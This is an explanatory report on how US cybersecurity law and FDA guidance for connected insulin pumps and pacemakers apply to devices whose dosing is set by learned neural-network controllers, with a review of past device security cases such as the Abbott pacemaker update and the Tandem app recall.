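# Applying the Cybersecurity Rules for Insulin Pumps and Pacemakers to AI-Controlled Medical Devices

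## Connected pumps, pacemakers and learned controllers

An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin of a person with diabetes, and a pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Software controls both, and most recent models also exchange data by radio with a phone or bedside monitor, which sends it over the internet to the manufacturer. Anyone who gained control of such a device could harm the patient, and security researchers have taken control of several. Regulators in the United States and the European Union therefore expect manufacturers to show, before selling a connected device, that it is secure and that they can keep it secure.

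These expectations developed around software that behaves the same way until the manufacturer replaces it. Researchers are now testing insulin systems in which a model fitted to data chooses the dose. Such a model can change after sale, either because the company refits it on newer data or because it keeps adjusting itself while the patient wears the device. Much of the security work is the same for these devices, but some of it depends on the software not changing, and a manufacturer or reviewer has to know which parts those are.

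### How an automated insulin system works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which makes a person ill over hours or days and damages organs over years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to unconsciousness and sometimes death.

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that adjusts the insulin dose in a loop with three parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells and sends the reading to a controller. The controller, a program, uses recent readings to predict where glucose is heading and calculate how much insulin to give. The pump delivers that amount, and the sensor later picks up the effect. The sensor reading lags behind blood glucose, and rapid-acting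 insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak, so the controller must act on a forecast. A system that carries only insulin also cannot undo a dose.

In October, Isaacs (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* that most automated insulin delivery systems still rely on the user to announce meals and exercise, and that a new consensus framework sets out what a "fully closed-loop" system, which works without those announcements, has to achieve. Manufacturers are moving in that direction. Bellini (2026), also in *Diabetes Dialogue*, covered a first trial, in 24 adults, of a MiniMed algorithm that makes meal announcements optional. As users give less input, the software makes more of the dosing decisions and fewer people check each dose.

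The controller's location varies between systems. In Omnipod 5, a pump worn as a patch, the controller is inside the patch, according to *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®*. Control-IQ+, from the American pump maker Tandem, is software only and runs on compatible pumps, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record reproduced by Innolitics (2025). CamAPS FX runs in a phone app. In the version that *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes, the app reads the sensor and directs the pump over Bluetooth, setting a new rate every 8 to 12 minutes. A phone fault in that system can therefore lead to an incorrect dose.

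Even when the controller runs on the pump, a phone is usually part of the system. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* notes that the MiniMed 770G sends its readings and doses to an app, and in June 2026 MiniMed launched its first pump that the wearer controls from an app (MiniMed, 2026). The app sends the data to the manufacturer's server, which stores it for the patient and the clinic. New software can reach the pump through the same server and app.

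### How clinicians program and monitor a pacemaker

A pacemaker is a sealed, battery-powered implant. It senses the heart's own electrical activity, usually through wires called leads, and sends a pulse when an expected beat does not occur. A clinician chooses settings such as the minimum heart rate and the pulse strength in the clinic, using a dedicated computer called a programmer that exchanges data with the implant at short range.

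Between clinic visits, a bedside monitor or phone app collects data from the pacemaker on its battery, its leads and any abnormal rhythms it has recorded. The monitor or app sends this data to the manufacturer's server, and the clinic reads it on a website. In ordinary practice, this remote connection carries data out of the implant but not new pacing settings in, so it gives an attacker fewer openings than the connection to a pump that takes commands from a phone. But a pacemaker stays in the body for around ten years and replacing it requires surgery, so the manufacturer cannot easily change the hardware it chose at the start.

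### Firmware, equations and learned controllers

Firmware is the software stored in a device's memory that runs its hardware. Fixed firmware produces the same output from the same readings and settings until the manufacturer replaces it with a new version. Security practice relies heavily on this, because a tester can examine one version and the result holds for every unit that runs it.

Conventional controllers are rules or equations that engineers wrote. A rule might stop insulin whenever the forecast falls below a threshold. The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the oldest designs, uses a formula of this form:

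insulin rate = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of past e) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

Here *e* is the gap between measured glucose and the target, and the three constants set how strongly the pump reacts to the current gap, its history and its direction. Model predictive control (MPC) is more elaborate. It uses equations for how glucose responds to insulin to forecast the next few hours, then picks the dose that should keep glucose nearest the target. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a crossover trial in which a personalised MPC kept people in the target range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID. They add that MPC does worse when its equations fit the patient badly. Even then, an engineer can identify the term that went wrong.

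A learned controller is a model that sets or adjusts a device's treatment and is fitted to data rather than written as rules. It is usually a neural network, which multiplies its inputs (such as recent glucose readings and doses) by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats this over several layers to produce a dose. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs match the desired ones across many examples. The code that does the multiplying is short and generic, and nearly everything that determines the dose is in the weights.

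An attacker can change the treatment by altering the learned controller's file of numbers, without changing any code. A reviewer who reads all the code will also learn very little about what the pump will do at 3 a.m. when glucose is 80 mg/dL and falling.

### Three cases of model change

A locked model keeps the weights it had on the day of release. Like fixed firmware, it always gives the same dose for the same inputs, even if nobody can explain the dose by reading the weights. Every pump on a given release has the same model.

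In retraining, the manufacturer fits the model again on new data and releases the new weights as a dated, numbered version, which it can test before anyone wears the device. But retraining may change the device's behaviour across the whole range of inputs, whereas a conventional patch tends to alter one function. The new data also give attackers a way to attack the device.

On-device adaptation means that a model's parameters change while the device is in use, without a new release from the manufacturer. After a few weeks, each patient may have a different model, and the manufacturer has not tested the one a given patient is wearing.

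The distinctions are less clear in practice, because several systems on sale already adapt. As it runs, CamAPS FX recalculates the wearer's insulin sensitivity and how long a dose stays active. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* (Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues, 2025) describes the MiniMed 780G as PID combined with fuzzy logic (graded rules in place of sharp thresholds), and *Closed-loop therapy* describes it as having "adaptive learning". *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports routine use of a tubeless system with an adaptive algorithm among Italian children in 2025 and 2026. Control-IQ adapts less and works from basal rates and correction factors that someone has programmed, as *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* explains.

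So regulators have already accepted a narrow form of on-device adaptation. But CamAPS FX adapts only a small number of clinically meaningful quantities, and its equations stay fixed. A designer can set lower and upper limits on insulin sensitivity and justify both to a reviewer. Individual neural network weights have no such clinical meaning, and a reviewer could tell little about the dose from the permitted range of each weight.

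### Learned controllers in trials and on sale

No company appears to sell an insulin system that doses with a neural network, though this is not certain because manufacturers do not publish their code. Published descriptions of the main systems show PID, predictive and rule-based control, and Al-Dhaleai and colleagues treat neural-network control as experimental. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) includes seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management of any kind, found in a search up to July 2026. A neural network did the controller's work in only two of them. In a third, a network acted as a safety layer, suspending insulin when it predicted low glucose.

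Both neural-network controllers came from the University of Virginia, whose Center for Diabetes Technology also created the system Tandem sells as Control-IQ. *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (Swenson, 2024), a report for the university, describes the earlier trial, in which 15 adults with type 1 diabetes each spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel. The university's existing MPC algorithm controlled their insulin in one session and a neural network did in the other, in random order. The researchers had trained the network to imitate the MPC algorithm, using about 4.5 million simulated days of its operation.

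| Measure | Neural network | Original MPC algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

These figures are from Rodrigues and colleagues, who also report that the two programs' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour when run on identical inputs. The trial was too small and short to establish that the network is no worse than the original, but it does show that a network can copy a trusted controller closely and run about six times faster, which suits a pump with a weak processor. The network was in effect a locked model, and it learned from a simulation of another program, so the trial is not evidence that learning from patients improves treatment. The university hopes to go further. Swenson mentions an algorithm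 that improves on data from thousands of users, which is retraining, and the centre's director, Boris Kovatchev, spoke of one that learns from the person wearing it, which is on-device adaptation.

The later Virginia system, AIDANET, aims to work without meal announcements. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a crossover pilot in which six adults spent a week on AIDANET and a week on their usual care. Time in range was 66.4% on AIDANET and 63.3% on usual care, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% and 0.9%, but these differences mean little with six people. The engineering result is more useful here. Rodrigues and colleagues give the network's size as 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 for the previous version. At four bytes per weight, 11 kilobytes holds fewer than 3,000 weights.

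*AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* (Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger trial comparing AIDANET with usual care in 34 adults and adolescents. Participants used AIDANET for five days under supervision in a hotel and seven days at home. Mean glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL, and meal doses fell from four a day to none. The hotel stay may have improved AIDANET's results, since usual care had no such supervision. Type 1 Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?*, which seems to summarize the same trial, adds that low glucose interrupted 16 of 82 exercise sessions.

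More trials are under way or planned. Decentrialz's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET*, a copied registry entry, lists a 40-person study of AIDANET at home with Tandem as collaborator. Tandem Diabetes Care also signed a multi-year agreement with the university in January 2025 to develop fully automated systems. Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, another registry entry, describes a 50-person trial, due to end in April 2027, that adds dosing based on learned meal patterns. Veeva's *The Pediatric Artificial Pancreas Automated Initialization Trial* describes a pilot with children under six in which the learning happens away from the pump. An AI "Advisor" sets and adapts the parameters of an ordinary Control-IQ system, which is linked to a cloud dashboard.

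Cardiac devices are further from AI-controlled treatment than insulin pumps are. The AI in commercial use mostly analyzes recordings on a server after the implant has sent them. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, for example, filters false alarms from an implanted heart monitor that gives no treatment. No pacemaker on sale appears to use a neural network to decide when to pace, and a battery that has to last ten years is one reason to keep heavy computing outside the body. An error or an attack on the server can still hide a dangerous rhythm from the clinic, but it does not directly change what the implant does to the heart.

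### Who authorises these devices

In the United States, the manufacturer sends the FDA a premarket submission, which the agency uses to decide whether the company may sell the device. There are three main routes. Under a 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. De Novo is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no such precedent. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to the highest-risk devices, including pacemakers, and requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence. Control-IQ went through De Novo in December 2019 as the first controller of its type, and its successor, Control-IQ+, went through 510(k) in February 2025. The EU has no central agency that approves devices, so the manufacturer engages a notified body, a private organisation designated by an EU state,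 which audits the company and examines the technical file. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell the device. A device can be authorised at different times in the US and the EU. For use in type 2 diabetes, Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ receives CE-Mark for T2D as well as T1D during pregnancy* dates the CE mark for Control-IQ+ to June 2026, 16 months after FDA clearance, whereas the MiniMed 780G received its CE mark two months before its US authorisation. A company that retrains its model often could end up with different versions in the US and the EU.

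### The example pump

The example insulin pump and all its figures are invented. Its learned controller is a small neural network, stored and run on the pump, that reads the wearer's glucose every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. A dose limiter, which is fixed code outside the network, caps what the network can command. The pump connects to a phone app, and through the app to the manufacturer's server, which collects glucose and dosing data and sends updates.

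About 40,000 of these pumps are in use. The network takes a reading every five minutes, so it makes 288 decisions a day for each wearer, or about 11.5 million in total. The manufacturer locks the weights when it releases a version, and plans to retrain the network every quarter on data from its users and send the new weights to every pump. A variant that also adjusts its weights while the patient wears it serves as the example of on-device adaptation.

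## The pump and pacemaker security cases behind the rules

The example pump takes commands by radio and gets new software through a phone. Real pumps and implants have had serious faults in both, and cases from 2008 onward shaped much of what regulators now ask for. In several cases, the flaw was harder to fix than to find because patients were already wearing the device or had it implanted in their chests.

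### Demonstrations on a defibrillator and an insulin pump

An implantable defibrillator paces the heart like a pacemaker and can also deliver a large shock to stop a potentially fatal rhythm. In 2008 a group led by Tadayoshi Kohno, Kevin Fu and the cardiologist William Maisel tested one on a laboratory bench, with data for a made-up patient. The University of Washington, where Kohno worked, reported that the group wirelessly read the patient's name, diagnosis and live heart signal, turned off the therapy settings, and triggered a shock that could cause a lethal rhythm. The defibrillator accepted instructions from equipment other than a clinic's programmer. The group tested only one model, so the study doesn't show how many devices had the flaw.

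The obvious remedy is authentication, where the device checks who sent a command before acting on it. This is awkward in an implant because checking messages uses power, and an emergency team may need access without the key held by the patient's clinic. The group built three prototype defences, including one that authenticated requests, and none drew on the implant's battery.

In August 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, took control of his own insulin pump on stage at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* (Robertson, 2011) reports that an attacker could use the same flaws to make a stranger's pump give the wrong dose. Radcliffe at first withheld the manufacturer's name, then identified it as Medtronic three weeks later.

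InformationWeek (2011) reported that Radcliffe's demonstration prompted two members of Congress to write to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. A staff backgrounder, the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Medical Devices* (2012), also gives such demonstrations as the reason for the request. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012) found that the FDA's 2001 and 2006 reviews of the two hacked products had considered accidental threats, such as electromagnetic interference, but not deliberate ones. The FDA told GAO that until recently it had not thought deliberate attacks were a realistic possibility.

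GAO examined only three devices and warned against generalising from them. It recommended that the FDA widen its reviews, and later closed the recommendation as implemented, citing the FDA's June 2013 guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions. The link between the demonstrations and the first guidance is therefore documented, while links between the later cases and particular rules are mostly inferred from what went wrong and when.

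### Two pumps that their makers did not fully repair

In July 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using the Hospira Symbiq pump because of a security flaw. The pump delivered drugs to hospital patients and exchanged data with the hospital's information system. Billy Rios, an independent researcher, had found that someone could reach it through the hospital network and change the dose. The government advisory on the flaw, *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), now held by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rated the skill an attacker would need as medium. Hospira declined to say how many pumps were affected, according to iHealthBeat's *FDA Urges Hospitals To Stop Using Hackable Medication Pump*.

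Hospitals could disconnect the pump from the network, but staff would then have to update the drug library on each pump by hand. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) warned that this was laborious and prone to entry errors. Hospira was also working on an update to close the exposed connections, but it had already stopped making the pump for unrelated reasons and had set 31 May 2015 as its retirement date. The government first circulated its advisory, on a restricted portal, about three weeks after that date. Hospitals still had the pumps, and third parties were still selling them. The case supports what regulators call end-of-support planning, in which the manufacturer says in advance how long it will supply fixes and what users should do afterwards.

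The Animas OneTouch Ping, an insulin pump from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, came with a wireless remote that doubled as a glucose meter. In October 2016, ICS-CERT, then the government's response team for industrial systems, reported that the remote and the pump exchanged all their messages unencrypted. Radcliffe had found the problem, this time while working for the security company Rapid7. Johnson & Johnson wrote to about 114,000 patients in the United States and Canada, according to a Reuters story in Scientific American, and called the chance of unauthorised access "extremely low" because an attacker would need expertise, special equipment and proximity. That argument is reasonable for a pump with no internet connection, but it would not help the maker of the example pump, which is connected to the internet.

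Animas did not plan a firmware update. In a statement published by CERT/CC (2016), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, the company said that worried patients could turn the radio off. They would then have to enter their glucose readings on the pump by hand. As with Symbiq, the workaround removed one risk by adding manual steps, which also cause dosing errors. The Animas case supports the expectations that commands be protected and that devices can be updated after sale.

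The company had time to prepare, because CERT/CC notified it of the flaw in May 2016 and the flaw did not become public until October, when the letters went out. This roughly follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone reports a flaw to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer assesses it and arranges a remedy before the details become public.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

St. Jude Medical had no such time to prepare. In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting that St. Jude's share price would fall, published a report of security flaws in the company's cardiac devices. St. Jude disputed the report and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Patients therefore heard about the alleged flaws from a firm that stood to profit from the alarm, while the manufacturer denied the flaws and had no fix to offer. The FDA had already published draft guidance on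 handling flaws after sale in January 2016, before either the St. Jude or the Animas flaws became public, so the dispute did not prompt the draft. The final guidance appeared that December.

The FDA confirmed flaws in St. Jude's home transmitter in January 2017, about the time Abbott bought the company. The implants were harder to fix than the transmitter, which received its patch automatically according to Menon's (2026) review of the FDA's security alerts, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*.

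Abbott's pacemaker update followed in August 2017. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes three flaws. A nearby attacker could bypass the pacemaker's authentication and send it commands. The pacemaker also did not limit how many radio wake-up requests it answered, so an attacker could drain the battery. Two older product families sent patient data unencrypted. CISA judged that exploiting the flaws would take high skill. Unlike the bench-tested defibrillator of 2008, these devices had an authentication check for commands, so a reviewer has to assess how well such a check works as well as whether one exists.

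About 465,000 patients in the United States had an affected pacemaker, and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the total at 750,000. The FDA classed the update as a recall in its notice, reprinted as *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Under US device law, a recall can also be a correction made in place, and nobody had to have a pacemaker removed. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the FDA and Abbott advised against precautionary removal or replacement of the devices.

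Installing the update took about three minutes, but the patient had to be in the clinic, where a health worker sent the new firmware with a programming device. Meanwhile, the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA suggested discussing the update at the next scheduled visit and left the decision to the doctor and patient.

Doctors had to weigh the update's benefits against the risk of installing it. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) described the expected malfunction rates as well below 1%. Abbott gave doctors exact figures from its earlier firmware updates. The right-hand column below applies those figures to all affected US patients.

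| Malfunction during update | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Old firmware reloads because the update is incomplete | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

Fourteen failures is a small number, but there were no known attacks to compare it with. A failed pacemaker means urgent surgery for most patients, but it could be fatal within minutes for someone whose heart barely beats without pacing. Abbott's medical advisory board therefore suggested updating these patients' devices only where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the device immediately. A doctor could reasonably decline the update for a patient who depended on pacing.

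Many patients did not get the firmware update, at least at first. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The absence of failures is reassuring but provides little evidence about the rarest outcome. Ruling out a 0.003% rate of that outcome with 95% confidence would take about 100,000 consecutive updates without it. *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices* mentions reported cases in which a firmware update caused a malfunction when clinicians later connected to the pacemaker, and advises particular care with patients who depend on pacing.

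Abbott released a similar update for its defibrillators in April 2018. JD Supra put the number of implanted devices at more than 350,000. The American Hospital Association (2018) reported that the update also included a warning for batteries that could run down suddenly, so patients who declined the security fix went without that warning too. Some older models could not take the update, but their radio communication could be switched off instead.

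Partial uptake of the updates later caused harm. Medical Xpress (2022) reported on a woman whose Abbott defibrillator had dropped into backup mode, in which it delivers a shock whenever the heart rate exceeds 146 beats per minute. She had a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, at rates above 150, and her doctors concluded that the device had most likely shocked her in response to it. Devices most often switch to backup mode when the home transmitter has newer software and the implant still has old firmware. Almost 75% of the affected defibrillators had this mismatch, which arises easily because a transmitter can be updated at home overnight, while the implant has to wait for a clinic visit. The woman left the emergency department with her settings restored and the firmware updated.

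For a learned controller, the number of updates matters as much as the risk of each. Abbott asked its pacemaker patients to accept one security update. The maker of the example pump plans four releases a year for 40,000 pumps, or 160,000 installations a year. At Abbott's rates, that would mean about 258 incomplete updates, 37 pumps with lost settings and five dead pumps annually. This is only a rough guide, because the rates come from a different kind of device and a wearer can replace a dead pump with a syringe. Still, a manufacturer that retrains every quarter takes on this risk each time, even when there is no security flaw to fix. It also has to expect that some pumps will run new weights on older firmware.

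### Medtronic's programmers and insulin pumps

An attacker can also use the software update process. In October 2018 the FDA warned about the devices clinics use to program Medtronic's cardiac implants. These programmers downloaded their own software over the internet, and Menon explains that they did not first verify that they had a secure connection to Medtronic's network, so an outsider might have supplied altered software. Medtronic blocked the affected programmers from the network, after which company representatives had to deliver updates by USB stick. The case supports checking the origin of every update, including files of AI model weights.

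In June 2019, almost eight years after Radcliffe named Medtronic, the FDA warned that an unauthorised person could change the settings on some of the company's older MiniMed insulin pumps. Too much insulin could cause hypoglycaemia, and an interruption in delivery could cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with an update, so it recalled 11 models and offered replacements. It had identified about 4,000 people in the United States who might still be using one. Patients waiting for a replacement were told to keep the pump under their control, keep its serial number private and watch their glucose closely.

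The pacemaker case is the clearest argument for requiring that devices can accept updates. Replacing 4,000 external pumps is expensive but feasible, whereas replacing 465,000 pacemakers would have meant surgery for every patient and would almost certainly have hurt more people than the security flaw.

A September 2022 alert covered the MiniMed 600 series, which includes the 630G and 670G. FDA's *Cybersecurity*, the agency's running list of such alerts, describes a weakness in how the pump communicates with its other components. Someone nearby could gain access while the wearer was pairing the pump with, say, a new glucose transmitter, and then make the pump deliver too much or too little insulin. The entry does not give the number of affected pumps. Medtronic sent wearers instructions, chiefly to turn off the remote dosing feature and to pair components in private. An attack was less likely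 than in 2019 because the opening was brief, but the remedy relied on every wearer reading a letter and following it. The case supports extending authentication to the moment when two devices first connect. The 670G adjusts background insulin automatically, so these concerns had by then reached pumps in which software controls some of the dosing.

### The Tandem app recall

An ordinary software fault led to the most reported injuries in these cases. In March 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down and stop delivering insulin sooner than the wearer expected. The FDA put the recall, which covered about 85,900 users, in its most serious class. By mid-April the agency had received 224 reports of injury and none of death.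 Tandem fixed the fault in a newer version of the app.

Tandem's dosing software runs on the pump and was working correctly. The fault was in the app, but it still affected treatment through the battery. A manufacturer might have tested the app's new version only lightly because it regarded the app as a mere display. The app was easy to update, so Tandem could send a corrected version quickly, but the faulty version had reached so many people for the same reason. Rules that require manufacturers to be able to patch quickly should therefore also require them to test each patch on the whole system, including its effect on power.

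### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The recent cases involve a wider range of equipment. In January 2025 the FDA warned about Contec and Epsimed patient monitors, which display vital signs but give no treatment. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) lists several other cases. The most serious for patients involves the Automated Impella Controller, the bedside unit that runs a temporary heart pump. An attacker with network or physical access could take control of it or make the pump stop unexpectedly. In 2026 the FDA also acted on a flaw in the Portrait Core monitoring system that could disrupt monitoring or alarms.

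Patel and colleagues report that a cyber incident at Boston Scientific, which makes pacemakers and defibrillators, disrupted new activations of remote monitoring for certain cardiac devices. They describe no effect on the implants' therapy. A similar incident could be worse for the example pump, because the manufacturer's server also holds the retraining data and sends out the model's weights.

Publicised cases are a small part of the total. *Medical Device Cybersecurity*, FDA's summary of its security team's first ten years, reports 17 safety alerts but 68 cybersecurity-related recalls.

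### Known harm from attacks

No patient is known to have been harmed by an attack on a pump or pacemaker. The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in any case on its alert list, and of no device in clinical use that anyone has purposely targeted. The list includes the Abbott, Hospira and MiniMed alerts described above, but not the Impella controller. The known injuries came from a faulty app and a half-completed update.

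Attacks of this kind may be very rare, since exploiting most of the flaws required a skilled attacker near a particular patient and offered little money, or some may have gone unnoticed. GAO pointed out in 2012 that the FDA's system for reporting injuries was built around clinical problems, and that the people filing reports might not recognise a security problem. An overdose commanded by an attacker would look much like one caused by a miscounted meal or a failing sensor. It seems more likely that attacks have been rare for the devices sold so far, but that depends heavily on the attacker having to be close by, and a pump that takes its dosing model from a server does not have that protection.

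## Establishing what US law requires of the device

Until 2023 the FDA had no statute specifically on the cybersecurity of medical devices. It relied on its general power to judge whether a device was safe and effective, and on nonbinding guidance. On 29 December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices, effective 29 March 2023. The section applies only to a "cyber device", so the maker of a learned controller must first check whether its product is one.

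### Whether section 524B covers the device

The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, has three criteria, and a device has to meet all of them:

1. It includes software that the company seeking authorisation has validated, installed or authorised, either as a device in itself or inside one.
2. It has the ability to connect to the internet.
3. It has technological features, again validated, installed or authorised by that company, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

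The FDA reads the second criterion broadly. Under its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device qualifies if it can connect to the internet by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to. Connections to a server or cloud provider count, as does any radio link, including Bluetooth. The FDA also counts magnetic induction, in which a clinic's programmer and an implant exchange data through coils held close together. A USB port counts too, even if only a technician uses it for brief servicing. The agency had proposed almost the same list in a draft, *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024), and kept it after public comment.

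The FDA argues that a device capable of connecting may end up connected even if the manufacturer didn't plan it, and points to the WannaCry ransomware that infected hospital devices in 2017. This argument is persuasive for a USB port on a hospital pump but weaker for a coil link, which reaches the internet only through the programmer at the other end. A court might not accept the FDA's reading, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes. But a manufacturer would have to litigate while its product stayed off the market, so most will probably comply.

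The example pump is a cyber device on any reading. It contains firmware and connects by radio to a phone, and through the phone to a server. The earlier pump cases show that such links can be vulnerable. The pump still qualifies if the wearer never installs the app, because the test is what the pump can do. The weights probably count as software too. The FDA relies partly on a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that includes data stored in hardware, and a file of weights in the pump's memory fits that definition.

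The test is broad enough that the FDA would treat the Animas OneTouch Ping, an older insulin pump with a radio remote but no internet connection, as a cyber device if a company submitted it today.

A pacemaker manufacturer might keep its model on a cloud server, which analyses each night's recordings and sends new pacing settings through the bedside monitor. The implant meets the test because it has firmware and a radio or coil link. The model on the server sets treatment, so it is very likely a device in its own right, and it is always online. Even if the FDA treated the server as mere support, the manufacturer would still have to secure it, because section 524B also covers "related systems". The FDA's examples of these include update servers and connections to hospital networks. Computers that train a model are not among the examples, but the FDA's general description of related systems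 as elements that the manufacturer controls is broad enough to include them. There is little doubt that the example pump's retraining server is covered, because it also sends out the updates.

Section 524B applies when a company submits a 510(k), a De Novo request, a premarket approval application or one of two rarer applications. Requests to run a clinical trial are not included, so the statute does not govern trials of new learned controllers. The guidance is broader and also applies to trials, to devices that need no submission and to devices that have software but no connection.

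### The duties in the statute

Section 524B(b) sets three duties and allows the FDA to add more by regulation. The first is to provide a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated disclosure. The second is to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure, and to supply patches. The third is to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the product's software components with their versions and suppliers.

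The statute is brief, and most of what a manufacturer puts in its file comes from the FDA's guidance. The FDA explains there that "should" marks a recommendation and that a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

| Subject | What the statute compels | What the FDA recommends in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time | Named staff, listed sources of information, periodic security testing |
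| Secure design | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | A threat model, diagrams of the system's security, penetration testing |
| Patches | A regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws, and faster action on critical ones | A written justification for the length of the cycle, based on risk |
| Software list | An SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | A machine-readable format, kept available to users |

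So a reviewer cannot reject the example pump merely because its maker did no penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into the device. The reviewer can ask what other evidence gives reasonable assurance, and for a networked insulin pump it is hard to think of a good substitute. The statute also requires a submission to include the information that the FDA may require to check compliance, which strengthens the reviewer's position. In practice the recommendations are therefore closer to a default, and a company that departs from them has to justify doing so.

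The FDA's quality rules are binding as well. Since 2 February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies run design and production. The standard requires manufacturers to manage risk throughout development and to validate the finished device, including its software. A company that never tested whether an outsider could alter its dosing software could breach these rules even if the FDA had published no cybersecurity guidance.

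### Special controls for pumps and glucose controllers

Automated insulin systems have their own binding security requirements, which predate section 524B. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new class of device and sets special controls, conditions that every later device in the class must meet. In 2019 it did this for both halves of an automated insulin system.

The regulation at 21 CFR 880.5730 covers "alternate controller enabled" infusion pumps, which can take commands from a separate controller. Such a pump must authenticate other devices when it pairs with them, a step later found to be weak in the MiniMed 600 series. It must exchange data securely and reliably, and it must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the controller, for instance by returning to a preset rate. It must also record critical events so that the communication can be audited.

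A companion regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, covers interoperable automated glycemic controllers, the class that the FDA created for Control-IQ. The manufacturer must have specifications for the sensors, pumps and host devices the controller works with, and a strategy for secure data transmission. It must also agree with the makers of those devices on who handles complaints and reports injuries.

The regulation defines the controller by its function, which is to calculate doses from glucose and other readings and command a pump to deliver them. A neural network fits that definition as well as a PID formula does, so the maker of the example pump could use both classes. Because the network runs on the pump, it would keep working without the phone, but if the glucose sensor were lost it would stop, and the pump would need a safe delivery rate that does not depend on the network. The maker should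 also store the version of the weights with each logged event, so that someone investigating an overdose can tell which model commanded it.

### How the guidance developed

The FDA issued its first final guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions on 2 October 2014, after the 2013 document that GAO cited. Guidance on handling flaws after sale followed in 2016. On 27 September 2023, the FDA replaced the 2014 guidance with a much fuller version, which agency staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2023). They described five security objectives the FDA would use to review devices and asked manufacturers to assess the whole system, not just the device.

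Section 524B had been in force for six months when the FDA issued its 2023 guidance, but that guidance did not yet contain the agency's full interpretation of the section. The FDA set out that interpretation in a March 2024 draft and made it final on 27 June 2025. Its notice of the final version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), mentions added examples to clarify the statute's terms and clearer advice on changes unlikely to affect security. The FDA issued the current version on 3 February 2026, one day after the new quality rules took effect, and it refers to those rules throughout.

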